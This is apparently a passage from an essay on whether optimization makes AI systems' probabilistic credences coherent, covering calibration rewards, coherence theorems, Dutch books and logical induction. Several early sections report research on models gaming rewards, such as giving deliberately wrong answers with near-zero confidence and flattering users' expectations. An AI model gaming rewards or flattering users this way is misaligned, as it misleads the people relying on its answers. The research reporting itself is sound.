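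Developers also choose among models by their benchmark results, which is another form of optimization pressure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong and usually count "I don't know" as wrong. Under this grading, guessing can never score worse than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

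Human approval is even further from an accuracy score. Developers often collect people's ratings of responses and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, cite evidence that standard reward models favor answers that express high confidence. Training on human feedback also encourages models to agree with users, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*. If approval rises with confidence and agreement regardless of the truth, a model could earn the most reward by giving a 100% chance of rain to a user who expects rain and a 100% chance of dry weather to a user who expects it to stay dry. Raters who check the facts would reduce this problem, but even their approval need not be highest for an honest probability.

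### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Some researchers now put a scoring rule into the reward. In Damani and colleagues' method, the model gives an answer and a confidence q that the answer is correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

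p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

If a model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence q, then its expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. For a given answer, this is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With a 0.7 chance of being right, a model that states 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while one that states complete certainty earns 0.40.

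Without the reward for correctness, the model could score well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and assigning them a confidence of 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its lowest possible expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier or log score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

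The log score can cause this problem even alongside a reward of 1 for correctness. If the model has less than about a 65% chance of being right, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 can earn a higher expected reward. On a modified set of multi-paragraph questions, this reward produced 20% accuracy on the easiest questions and 2% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% when Tan and colleagues rewarded correctness alone. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but only slightly on another. The Brier version that Damani and colleagues used kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training in most tests.

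The theorems compare different credences in the same propositions, so they do not account for this kind of manipulation. Here the model chooses an answer and is scored on its credence that the answer is correct. It can therefore improve its score by choosing an answer whose correctness is easier to predict.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence, q. Their reward is log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for an incorrect one, with limits that keep it finite. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, calibration error on trivia questions fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions it did not improve, going from 0.282 to 0.293.

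Damani and colleagues' reward also produced better calibration on the training task, where calibration error was 0.03, than on the six other sets of questions, where it averaged 0.21. On those other sets, the model's confidences in rival answers could still add up to more than 1. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines a correctness reward with the Brier score, and uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its answer.

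These rewards usually score one proposition per question. Puri and colleagues extend the method to several answers at once, such as 0.40 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.30 for bronchitis. The model's penalty is the average of the Brier penalties for each answer. When only one answer can be right, a separate reward for correct formatting requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1. A model that stays within this limit may have learned to do so from the formatting reward, so this is weak evidence that the Brier term made it coherent.

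Models that choose among fixed options, such as Jev, can give a probability to every option. TypeSafe has not published how it trained Jev, but *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open imitation. The system picks option a with probability pₐ and receives a reward of cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting the probability makes confidence costly. The average training update is

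Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

∇ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases a quantity fastest. The minus sign means that training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, toward a lower Brier penalty. *SanSi* uses a version of the same reward. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) uses a reward that also covers the full distribution over options and gives extra weight to errors near the confidence levels at which a user would change a decision.

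### The best case for coherence

The objectives differ in what they score and in how they treat linked propositions.

| Training objective | What it scores | Strictly proper for that? | Are linked propositions scored together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Probability of the next token | Yes | Only rival next tokens |
| Correct answers only | The answer | No | No |
| Human approval | How much raters like the response | No | No |
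| Correctness plus a Brier term | Confidence in the model's own answer | Yes | Usually not |
| Brier score over fixed options | Probability of each option | Yes | Only options for the same question |

A strictly proper objective can favor coherence even if it scores every question separately. Suppose training gives a system some information x, such as today's weather measurements, and asks for a credence q in an event E. Let p be the probability of E given x, written P(E | x). In training, this is the proportion of cases with information x in which E happens. If s(1, q) is the penalty when E happens and s(0, q) is the penalty when it does not, the expected penalty is

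p·s(1, q) + (1 − p)·s(0, q)

Under a strictly proper score, the expected penalty for a given x is lowest only when the reported credence q equals p = P(E | x). A system that can answer differently for each x therefore minimizes its overall expected penalty by always reporting P(E | x).

By the same reasoning, the system's best answer for any other event F, given the same information x, is P(F | x). All these answers come from the single distribution P(· | x), so they are coherent. For example, the best answers for rain and no rain add up to 1 because P(rain | x) and P(no rain | x) do.

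This argument uses expected accuracy and does not need dominance. It also identifies which coherent credences are best, such as 0.2 and 0.8 for Joshua's coin.

The average gain can be much larger than the gain dominance guarantees. Under the Brier score, the average gain from moving to the correct conditional probabilities equals their squared distance from the system's credences. For the weather system, dominance guarantees a gain of only 0.02. If its measurements make rain 90% likely, moving to 0.9 and 0.1 gains 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 on average. Most of this gain comes from using the evidence better, which also makes the credences coherent.

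The same derivation applies to pretraining, where E is the event that the next token is "yes". The best predictor reports the probability of "yes" given the preceding text, so its credences about text are coherent. To make its credences about the world coherent, training has to score them against the truth.

The wording of a question can act as evidence. Suppose quiz writers prefer questions whose correct answer is yes, so that yes is correct for 60% of questions of the form "Is it A?" and 60% of those of the form "Is it not A?". With no other information, the best credence in yes is 0.6 for both forms, even though training scores credences against the truth. The system sees a different question in each case, so a single distribution over facts and questions could produce both numbers, and we might hesitate to call them incoherent. But if a tester chooses the wording at random, the wording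 is not evidence about A, and a credence of 0.5 in each would have a lower total Brier penalty whether or not A is true. Developers could remove the effect of wording by asking about every fact in both forms during training.

Limited capacity can also make incoherent credences the best available. Imagine three equally likely outcomes, A, B and C, and a system too simple to distinguish the questions "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and "Is it A or B?". The correct probabilities are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, but the system has to give all three questions the same number. If the questions are equally common, the number with the lowest expected Brier penalty is their average, 4/9. These credences are incoherent because the credence in "A or B" should equal the sum of the other two, which is 8/9. A capable model can tell these questions apart, but it may fail in a similar way when the relation between two questions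 is hard to work out.

Expected loss also does not directly constrain answers to questions unlike those in training. A model may apply what it has learned to new questions, but the results on other tasks show that this transfer is incomplete. Even on familiar topics, there may be too little data. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. A model that does not know a birthday can still be coherent by spreading its probability over the possible dates. But if nobody has trained it on questions about that person, no penalty directly connects its credence in "born in March" with its credence in "born on March 3".

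Finally, training may not reach the lowest expected penalty. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, a calibration reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a direct match between confidence and correctness is hard to combine with training a model to reason. Its alternative rewards the model for being more confident at points in its reasoning from which it is more likely to reach the right answer. A model can rank its confidences correctly without the numbers being coherent.

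A strictly proper score can fail in practice. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. A Brier reward based on each game's outcome should have favored the true probabilities, but it made calibration worse, because a single win or loss is a noisy guide to a probability and the training updates damaged the models' written reasoning. They then replaced the single outcomes with win rates from similar situations in past games and stopped the updates from changing the reasoning. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the betting market's calibration when it gave its forecasts directly.

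## Would optimization pressure remove credences because they are dominated?

Training against a strictly proper score can produce coherent credences by producing accurate ones. Yudkowsky argues that incoherent behavior is dominated, and that a process strong enough to produce a very capable system will also tend to remove dominated behavior. He therefore predicts coherence whether or not anyone scores the system's credences.

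### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument on Arbital has four steps:

1. Violations of coherence correspond to behavior that leaves an agent worse off than some alternative would.
2. Strong, general optimization removes such behavior if the better alternative is easy to see and cheap to compute.
3. If people can predict a violation in advance, an advanced system can afford to find and remove it. If a violation is large enough for people to care about, it costs the system enough to be worth removing.
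4. People therefore can't predict any specific large violation, and should reason about the system as if it were coherent.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a bet much like the earlier Dutch book. Someone who gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance will trade one apple for 0.8 apples guaranteed however the coin lands, because she values that guarantee at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She would also lose out if her probabilities added up to less than 1. If they added up to 0.9, she would refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because she would value the guarantee at only 0.99.

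The second step doesn't require anyone to recognize the behavior as irrational. The system or its programmers may notice that it keeps losing apples, or reinforcement learning may favor behavior that loses fewer. Because perfect coherence takes too much computation, the third step is limited to violations that people can predict.

Yudkowsky lists several ways the argument could fail. Some violations may do the system no harm, so removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power. Training might also produce a very capable system but leave one kind of incoherence uncorrected, as when rewards for correct answers don't depend on stated confidence. But the system would also have to tolerate the incoherence, or it would later remove it.

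Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power and preventing the system from improving itself or building successors. Some unusual designs might escape the argument, and an undiscovered alternative to probability theory might work better. A system could also have no violations that people can predict and still fit the coherent model poorly, though Yudkowsky knows of no such case. He advises developers not to rely on coherence for safety without other safeguards.

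Harmless incoherence may be common. The dominance theorem implies that incoherence carries some penalty whenever a suitable score covers all the credences involved. But if nobody scores or acts on the weather system's credence in "no rain", it can stay at 0.6 without penalty.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues against the claim that an agent will choose a dominated strategy in some situation unless it acts as if maximizing expected utility. He notes that several of the theorems people cite for this claim don't mention dominated strategies. One that does, the complete class theorem, assumes that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

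Thornley describes an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. It still can't rank them when a dollar is added to the egg, so it isn't indifferent between them. A trader might offer it the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, and then offer the egg alone in exchange for the album. An agent that accepts both trades loses a dollar. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

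Some commenters replied that an agent with this policy would come to look, from the outside, as if it could rank everything. Thornley answered that this might take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter pointed out that a strategy can also be dominated because it passes up free money. A third noted that remembering past refusals takes up resources, and that an agent can't protect itself from a clever adversary just by refusing trades. Thornley conceded that an advanced system might not know in advance which trades it will face, which would strengthen the case for another of the requirements, that preferences be transitive.

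A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, gives an example of undominated behavior that maximizes no expected utility. A player can either refuse to play or name a whole number. If she names one, she wins unless it matches a hidden number. Refusing is undominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one. But whatever probabilities she has, some number is so unlikely to be the hidden one that naming it has a higher expected utility than refusing.

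These objections are much weaker against the first step of the argument about credences. For finite lists of propositions and suitable scores, credences are undominated if and only if they are coherent. A bettor can follow a version of Thornley's policy, but this doesn't make its credences more accurate. Suppose the weather system pays $60 for a $100 ticket on rain and then refuses to pay more than $40 for a ticket on no rain. It has avoided a certain loss, but its credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain still receive a Brier penalty of 0.52.

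Incoherence is also easier to identify in credences than in choices. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) notes that an agent paying to travel in a circle may value the round trip. Any series of choices fits some utility function over whole histories. But credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are incoherent, because no probability distribution assigns both.

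The prediction about credences is therefore weakest in its later steps. Thornley stresses that predicting what advanced agents will do requires different premises from showing what rationality requires. For example, one argument that rational agents can rank all their options assumes that the rationality of a choice does not depend on options that are no longer available. To predict that advanced agents will rank all their options, we would have to assume that they will ignore such options. Thornley doubts that they will, because an agent can protect itself by remembering them.

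A philosopher who argues that people should not hold dominated credences need not explain how anyone would get rid of them. But someone who predicts that capable AI systems will avoid such credences has to identify a process that finds better ones, favors them and makes them last. Competition is one common answer. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents a coherence theorem about preferences and then suggests that competition may select for agents that we can model as maximizing something.

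### Selection compares the rivals that exist

A dominance theorem shows that a better rival exists, but selection can favor only a rival that is available. Suppose A is true 90% of the time, and developers choose between two systems by their average Brier penalty. One has credence 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A, which is incoherent. The other has credence 0.5 in each. The incoherent system has the lower average penalty, so the developers would choose it.

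| Credences in A and not-A | Coherent? | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | No | 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | Yes | 0.045 | 1.445 | 0.185 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |

The developers will rightly choose the incoherent system, because its credences, unlike the other system's, carry information about A. They would also prefer it to a system with credences of 0.8 and 0.2. Of the coherent pairs in the table, only 0.85 and 0.15 dominates the incoherent pair. The pair with the best average score, 0.9 and 0.1, does not, because it scores worse than the incoherent pair when A is false.

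With enough candidates, selection would eventually reach credences of 0.9 and 0.1. But moving there from 0.9 and 0.2 lowers the average penalty by only 0.01, while moving from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.2 lowers it by 0.31. Better knowledge can therefore affect which system is selected much more than better coherence can.

Other advantages can outweigh coherence in the same way. A comment on *Agency and Coherence*, an essay about selection for consistent behavior, compares two agents racing through a multi-step search. One never makes an incoherent move and takes one unit of time per step. The other takes 0.99 units but goes wrong on 1% of steps. If a single error ruins the attempt, the faster agent wins more than half the time in races of up to 68 steps, since 0.99⁶⁸ is about 0.505. The coherent agent does better in longer races.

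### How small errors survive

The guaranteed Brier gain from becoming coherent shrinks with the square of the error. If the weather system's credences are 0.5 + e in rain and 0.5 + e in no rain, the gain is 2e², so it falls from 0.02 at e = 0.1 to 0.0002 at e = 0.01.

A gain this small is hard to detect in test results. Suppose two systems' penalties on each question also differ for unrelated reasons, by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1/√n. An advantage of 0.02 reaches twice the standard error after 100 questions, but an advantage of 0.0002 takes a million.

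Gradient training is more sensitive than selection among finished systems because it can adjust a credence directly. The slope of 2e² is 4e, so an error one-tenth as large produces one-tenth of the gradient toward coherence, even though correcting it can gain only one-hundredth as much. If nothing else affected these credences, each small training step would remove about the same fraction of the remaining error, and the credences would approach 0.5 quickly.

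But a weak pressure in another direction can stop them short. Suppose human raters slightly prefer answers that lean toward "yes", which adds a reward of 0.04e. Training then minimizes

2e² − 0.04e

The minimum is at e = 0.01, so the system settles on credences of 0.51 and 0.51. More training won't remove this error, because it is the best compromise between the two pressures. To get rid of it, developers would have to remove the bias in the ratings or give accuracy more weight.

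### Changing one answer changes others

If a system could adjust each credence separately, it could improve gradually. As Konek explains, the philosopher Julia Staffel showed that incoherent credences can always be moved closer to coherence in some way that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. For example, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55 takes the weather system halfway to coherence and gives it three-quarters of the guaranteed gain in accuracy.

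Training a neural network changes parameters that affect many answers at once, so an update that improves one pair of credences may make another pair worse.

Imagine a system with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and of 0.4 in frost and 0.4 in no frost. Training can change only one parameter, which raises or lowers all four credences by the same amount. Lowering them by 0.1 makes the rain credences coherent but moves the frost credences to 0.3 and 0.3. The total Brier penalty rises from 1.04 to 1.08, because the rain penalty falls by 0.02 and the frost penalty rises by 0.06. Raising all four by 0.1 makes the frost credences coherent but moves the rain credences to 0.7 and 0.7, and the total penalty again rises to 1.08.

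The best setting for this parameter leaves all four credences unchanged. Credences of 0.5 in everything would have a penalty of 1.00 whatever the weather, so they dominate the system's credences, but no setting of the parameter produces them. Perfect optimization would therefore leave the system incoherent on both subjects.

Large models have billions of parameters, so they are much less constrained than this system. They can probably represent a correction to the credences about rain that doesn't change those about frost. Training still has to find that correction, and it would put little pressure on the model to make it if questions about "no rain" are rare. Scale plausibly loosens these constraints, but this does not follow from the dominance theorem.

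### Dominated strategies in evolution

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members change strategies according to the strategies' payoffs. In the best-known model, the replicator dynamic, a strategy's growth rate is proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. A strategy dies out if another strategy always has a higher payoff, provided that every strategy is present at the start.

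Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, proved that this result is fragile. They considered all deterministic dynamics that meet four conditions:

- Growth rates change continuously with payoffs and with the makeup of the population.
- Away from equilibrium, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
- The population keeps changing while anyone could do better by switching.
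- Players can take up an unused strategy if it is the best available.

Every such dynamic lets a dominated strategy survive in some game. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. A fourth strategy works just like scissors but always has a slightly lower payoff. Under these dynamics, the population keeps cycling through the strategies. Whenever scissors is doing well, the dominated copy also does better than many of the alternatives, so players adopt both. From most starting points, the copy's share of the population never stops returning to levels above one-sixth.

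Other rules for switching do eliminate dominated strategies. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) found a condition that is sufficient and essentially necessary for elimination. Roughly, if a mixture of strategies has a higher payoff than a given strategy, the mixture's average growth rate must also be higher. Imitation does not always meet this condition. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) showed that dominated strategies can survive when imitation favors rare or common strategies.

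Hofbauer and Sandholm's result depends on payoffs that keep changing. If the population converges, only optimal strategies remain. A forecaster's Brier penalty depends on the forecast and the truth, not on other forecasters, so training against a fixed set of facts is a favorable case for the prediction that optimization removes dominated credences. Removal can still be slow when the difference in payoffs is small. Under the replicator dynamic with fixed payoffs, a strategy's share relative to a rival whose payoff is higher by d halves every 0.69/d units of time, which is about 35 units for d = 0.02 and about 3,500 for d = 0.0002.

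The result could matter more if rewards depend on what other systems do, or if developers keep changing tests and raters. Developers who copy popular training methods might also preserve an incoherent habit because it is common. These are analogies, since the theorems are about populations of players, not the training of a single network.

### Exploitation by adversaries

Opponents who look for inconsistencies could create stronger pressure towards coherence. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of agents with random reflexes. At first, incoherent agents lose resources only when they happen to meet a situation that exposes their incoherence. Once coherent agents appear, they can seek out and exploit the incoherent ones. According to the essay, most AI training takes place without such opponents, so the pressure is gentler, though it may still add up over a long time.

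Adversaries are better than accuracy scores at penalizing small errors. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using them in training, with limits on the size of their bets. Under those limits, the most an adversary can be sure to win equals the distance from the system's credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change in any single credence. The weather system's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.1 away from coherence. If the system buys a ticket on each outcome that pays 50 cents if correct, it spends 60 cents in total and gets back 50, a loss of 10 cents.

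| Credences in rain and no rain | Guaranteed Brier gain from repair | Sure loss, with total payouts on the tickets limited to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 10 cents |
| 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.0002 | 1 cent |

Adversaries can only exploit the inconsistencies they check for. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and a system gives each a credence of 0.4. Any two of these credences are coherent together, so an adversary who examines only pairs will find no guaranteed profit. One who examines all three can sell the system a ticket on each outcome for 40 cents, with the winning ticket paying $1. The adversary then collects $1.20 and pays out $1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* predicts that training against limited adversaries will teach coherence on new examples of the patterns they check, but not on more complex patterns.

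Exploitation can make a system's credences coherent only if the system bets at prices that match them. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, a Dutch book also requires the credences to stay fixed while the adversary places the bets. If buying the ticket on rain makes the weather system lower its credence in no rain to 0.4, the second half of the Dutch book fails. Finally, the losses must change the system, for example by causing its owner to retrain or replace it.

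Even then, the easiest defense may be to change how the system bets. If it refuses to pay more than $50 for tickets it values at $60, this Dutch book no longer works. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* notes that real bettors shouldn't buy and sell at the same price anyway, because the other party may know something they don't. This gap between buying and selling prices also keeps others from exploiting small incoherences. Exploitation may therefore remove the losing behavior without changing the credences.

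The available profits may be small too. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 14 forecasting questions about a stock on a given day and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee from its answers. This profit averaged about 0.2% of the stakes over 100 such cases. It reached 1% in 6 cases and 0.5% in 15, so a 0.5% trading fee would have eliminated it in the other 85. An automated trader making millions of bets could still lose a lot at these rates if an opponent could avoid most of the fees.

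An opponent who knows the odds can win more from a coherent system with inaccurate credences than from an incoherent system whose credences are closer to the truth. In the earlier example, A is true 90% of the time. The system with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A will pay $110 for two tickets, one that pays $100 if A is true and one that pays $100 if it is false, so it loses $10 for certain. The coherent system with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 can't suffer a certain loss, but someone who knows the odds can buy the ticket on A from it for $50 and sell it the ticket on not-A for $50, winning an average of $80. Competition of this kind would drive out the coherent system first.

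### High stakes

Higher stakes generally make errors more harmful, but they make incoherence more harmful only if someone acts on the inconsistent credences. Suppose a water company uses the weather system to decide whether to drain part of a reservoir, which it does if the chance of rain is above 55%, and whether to irrigate nearby fields, which it does if the chance of no rain is above 55%. If the system's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the company does both, and one of the two decisions will look wasteful the next day.

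The company might respond by making the credences coherent, which would be an example of the pressure Yudkowsky describes. To do so, its staff would have to notice the conflict and trace it to the two credences. They could instead use the credence in rain for both decisions and ignore the other credence. This would prevent the conflict just as well, but the underlying system would stay incoherent.

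If the stakes are high enough, developers may test for even rare conflicts in advance, but coherence would then come from deliberate engineering. The prediction requires high-stakes tasks that use many linked credences together, so that inconsistencies show up as failures without anyone looking for them.

### Systems that revise themselves

A system that inspects its own credences could use the dominance theorem directly. If it has credences of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A, it can work out that 0.85 and 0.15 would score better whether or not A is true. Training, by contrast, usually requires the truth, or a label standing in for it, to score a credence. The system could also correct each inconsistency without first incurring a loss from it. Yudkowsky expects an advanced agent to discover the coherence theorems, as people have, and recognize the general pattern behind its losses.

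The prediction is probably strongest for systems that revise their own credences, since self-revision doesn't depend on the right rival already existing or on a test sensitive enough to detect a tiny gain. But the system must consider the linked credences together, recognize how they are related, have a goal that accuracy serves, and be able to make lasting changes.

Current language models can often correct themselves within a conversation, but the correction normally has no effect on later conversations. For it to last, a model would need a persistent memory that it consults before answering, or some influence over its own training or its successors' training.

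The system also needs evidence to choose a good repair, as Joshua did with his coin. If it keeps its credence of 0.2 in not-A and lowers its credence in A from 0.9 to 0.8, it becomes coherent, but its average penalty rises from 0.19 to 0.20. To keep 0.9 in A and lower its credence in not-A to 0.1 instead, it must have evidence that its credence in A was the better of the two.

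## Can a system with limited computation be coherent?

A system can easily recognize when its credences in "rain" and "no rain" conflict, but other logical relations take long calculations to find, and no system has time to find them all.

### Certainty about every logical truth

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give this claim a credence of 0.1. But the digit is the same in every possible situation, so a coherent credence must be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, which makes 0.1 incoherent. Full coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, however complicated, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

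If the digit is a 7, a credence of 1 dominates a credence of 0.1, because its Brier penalty is 0 instead of 0.81. But nobody can identify this better credence without working out the digit. Dutch books have the same problem. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't. A bookmaker who knows that the digit is a 7 can pay the other person $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is, and be certain to make $90.

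A computer can find this digit almost instantly, but more computing power never removes the problem entirely, because no program can give a credence of 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every statement the axioms disprove.

We could relax the requirement by counting a situation as possible until the system has ruled it out. Ten digits are then possible, and a credence of 0.1 in each is coherent. Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard of this kind in 1967, under which an implication constrains someone's credences only once they have proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what credences we should have before the proof, when we may already suspect two claims are related.

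### Checking a list of credences

Coherence can be hard to check even without any difficult mathematics. Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.9 to each of these statements about tomorrow:

- There will be rain or frost, but not both.
- There will be frost or wind, but not both.
- There will be rain or wind, but not both.

These three credences are incoherent together, although any two of them are coherent. Rain, frost and wind can each happen or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. If all three happen or none does, all the statements are false. In the other six possibilities, exactly two statements are true. Coherent credences in the three statements therefore add up to at most 2, but these add up to 2.7.

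Each new independent proposition doubles the number of possibilities. Ten propositions give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Coherence is easy to check for some lists. For example, if exactly one outcome on a list must happen, we only need to check that the credences add up to 1. But the general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even checking a single credence can be hard. A credence of 1 in a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is coherent if and only if some combination of truth values makes the formula true. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem,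 the standard example of a hard problem in this family.

If a list of k credences is coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 possibilities produces it. Anyone who has that distribution can quickly check that it produces the credences, which is much easier than finding the distribution.

It can also be easy to produce coherent credences from scratch. A system could imagine 1,000 possible days in detail and set its credence in each proposition about the weather to the share of those days on which the proposition is true. If it always uses the same 1,000 days, its credences are coherent because they come from a single distribution. Imagining only one day would take even less work, but the system would then be certain about everything and often wrong. Even with 1,000 days, it would give a credence of 0 to any event that happens on none of them. The method also requires a quick way to tell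 whether a proposition is true on an imagined day, which isn't available for difficult mathematical claims. So limited computation doesn't rule out coherence on many everyday subjects, but it is harder to be coherent while also making good use of evidence and mathematics.

### A theorem and its lemma

Suppose we ask a system how likely a conjectured theorem T is to be true, and it answers 0.3. In a separate conversation, we ask about "L and T", where L is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove T. Reading L shows the system how a proof might go, and it gives "L and T" a credence of 0.6. These credences are incoherent if one believer holds both at the same time, because "L and T" can't be true unless T is.

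The system may have changed its credence in T between the two conversations. To find out, we can ask about T again in the second conversation. If it now gives T a credence of 0.65, its earlier answer is out of date and its current credences are coherent. If it still gives 0.3, its credences are incoherent at a single time.

People also change their minds by thinking, without learning anything new about the world. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner has credence 0.10 that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 after a minute's thought, 0.01 after a day's, and eventually 0. This sequence doesn't violate the relaxed standard of coherence, because the reasoner holds each credence at a different time.

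The two separate conversations about T are harder to classify. Before we asked anything, the system was disposed to answer 0.3 to one question and 0.6 to the other. If its credences are these dispositions, they were already incoherent. If it has a credence only after considering a question, then it formed the two credences with different amounts of help, and neither conversation contains incoherent credences. The first reading is more useful for the prediction about AI, because a scoring rule penalizes both answers however we describe them. Under the Brier score, replacing 0.3 and 0.6 with 0.45 and 0.45 lowers the total penalty by 0.045.

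But it may be better to raise the credence in T to 0.6. If we ask only about T, the system would have to find the lemma itself to do this, perhaps among thousands of candidates. Longer reasoning gives it a better chance but takes more computation. The inconsistency is easy to see once we have asked both questions, but the better answer to the first question may not meet Yudkowsky's condition of taking little computation.

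### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for reasoners that can't work out all the logical consequences of what they know. It is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books, and they describe it as a market:

1. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.
2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's credence.
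3. Computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices.
4. We value each trader's cash and shares under every assignment of truth values that the proved statements haven't yet ruled out.

A trader exploits the market if its worth never falls below some fixed level under any of these assignments, while its highest possible worth grows without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

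For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share every day. Until the theorem prover proves the statement, the trader risks losing the finite amount it has paid. After that, it gains 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the theorem prover will establish "A or B" but can never prove either one alone, and the reasoner sells shares in A for 20 cents and in B for 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and once "A or B" is on the list, those shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment.

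Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Each day, their program takes more traders from a list of the possible efficient traders and combines them into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. It then searches for prices that limit the combined trader's gain, whatever the truth turns out to be, to at most $0.50 on the first day, $0.25 on the second, and so on, so the total stays below $1.

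Suitable prices always exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, without sudden jumps. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Without this rule, a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" might have no stable price. Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false.

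The credences of a logical inductor converge, and their limits are coherent. Suppose A and B exclude each other, but the limiting price of "A or B" is 10 cents less than the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. Once the theorem prover has proved that A and B exclude each other and the prices have settled, a trader can buy "A or B" and sell A and B every day. The shares' values cancel out, so the trader keeps about 10 cents each time and exploits the market.

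Logical inductors can also learn patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if finding a proof would take far longer. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, its credence on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 0.1.

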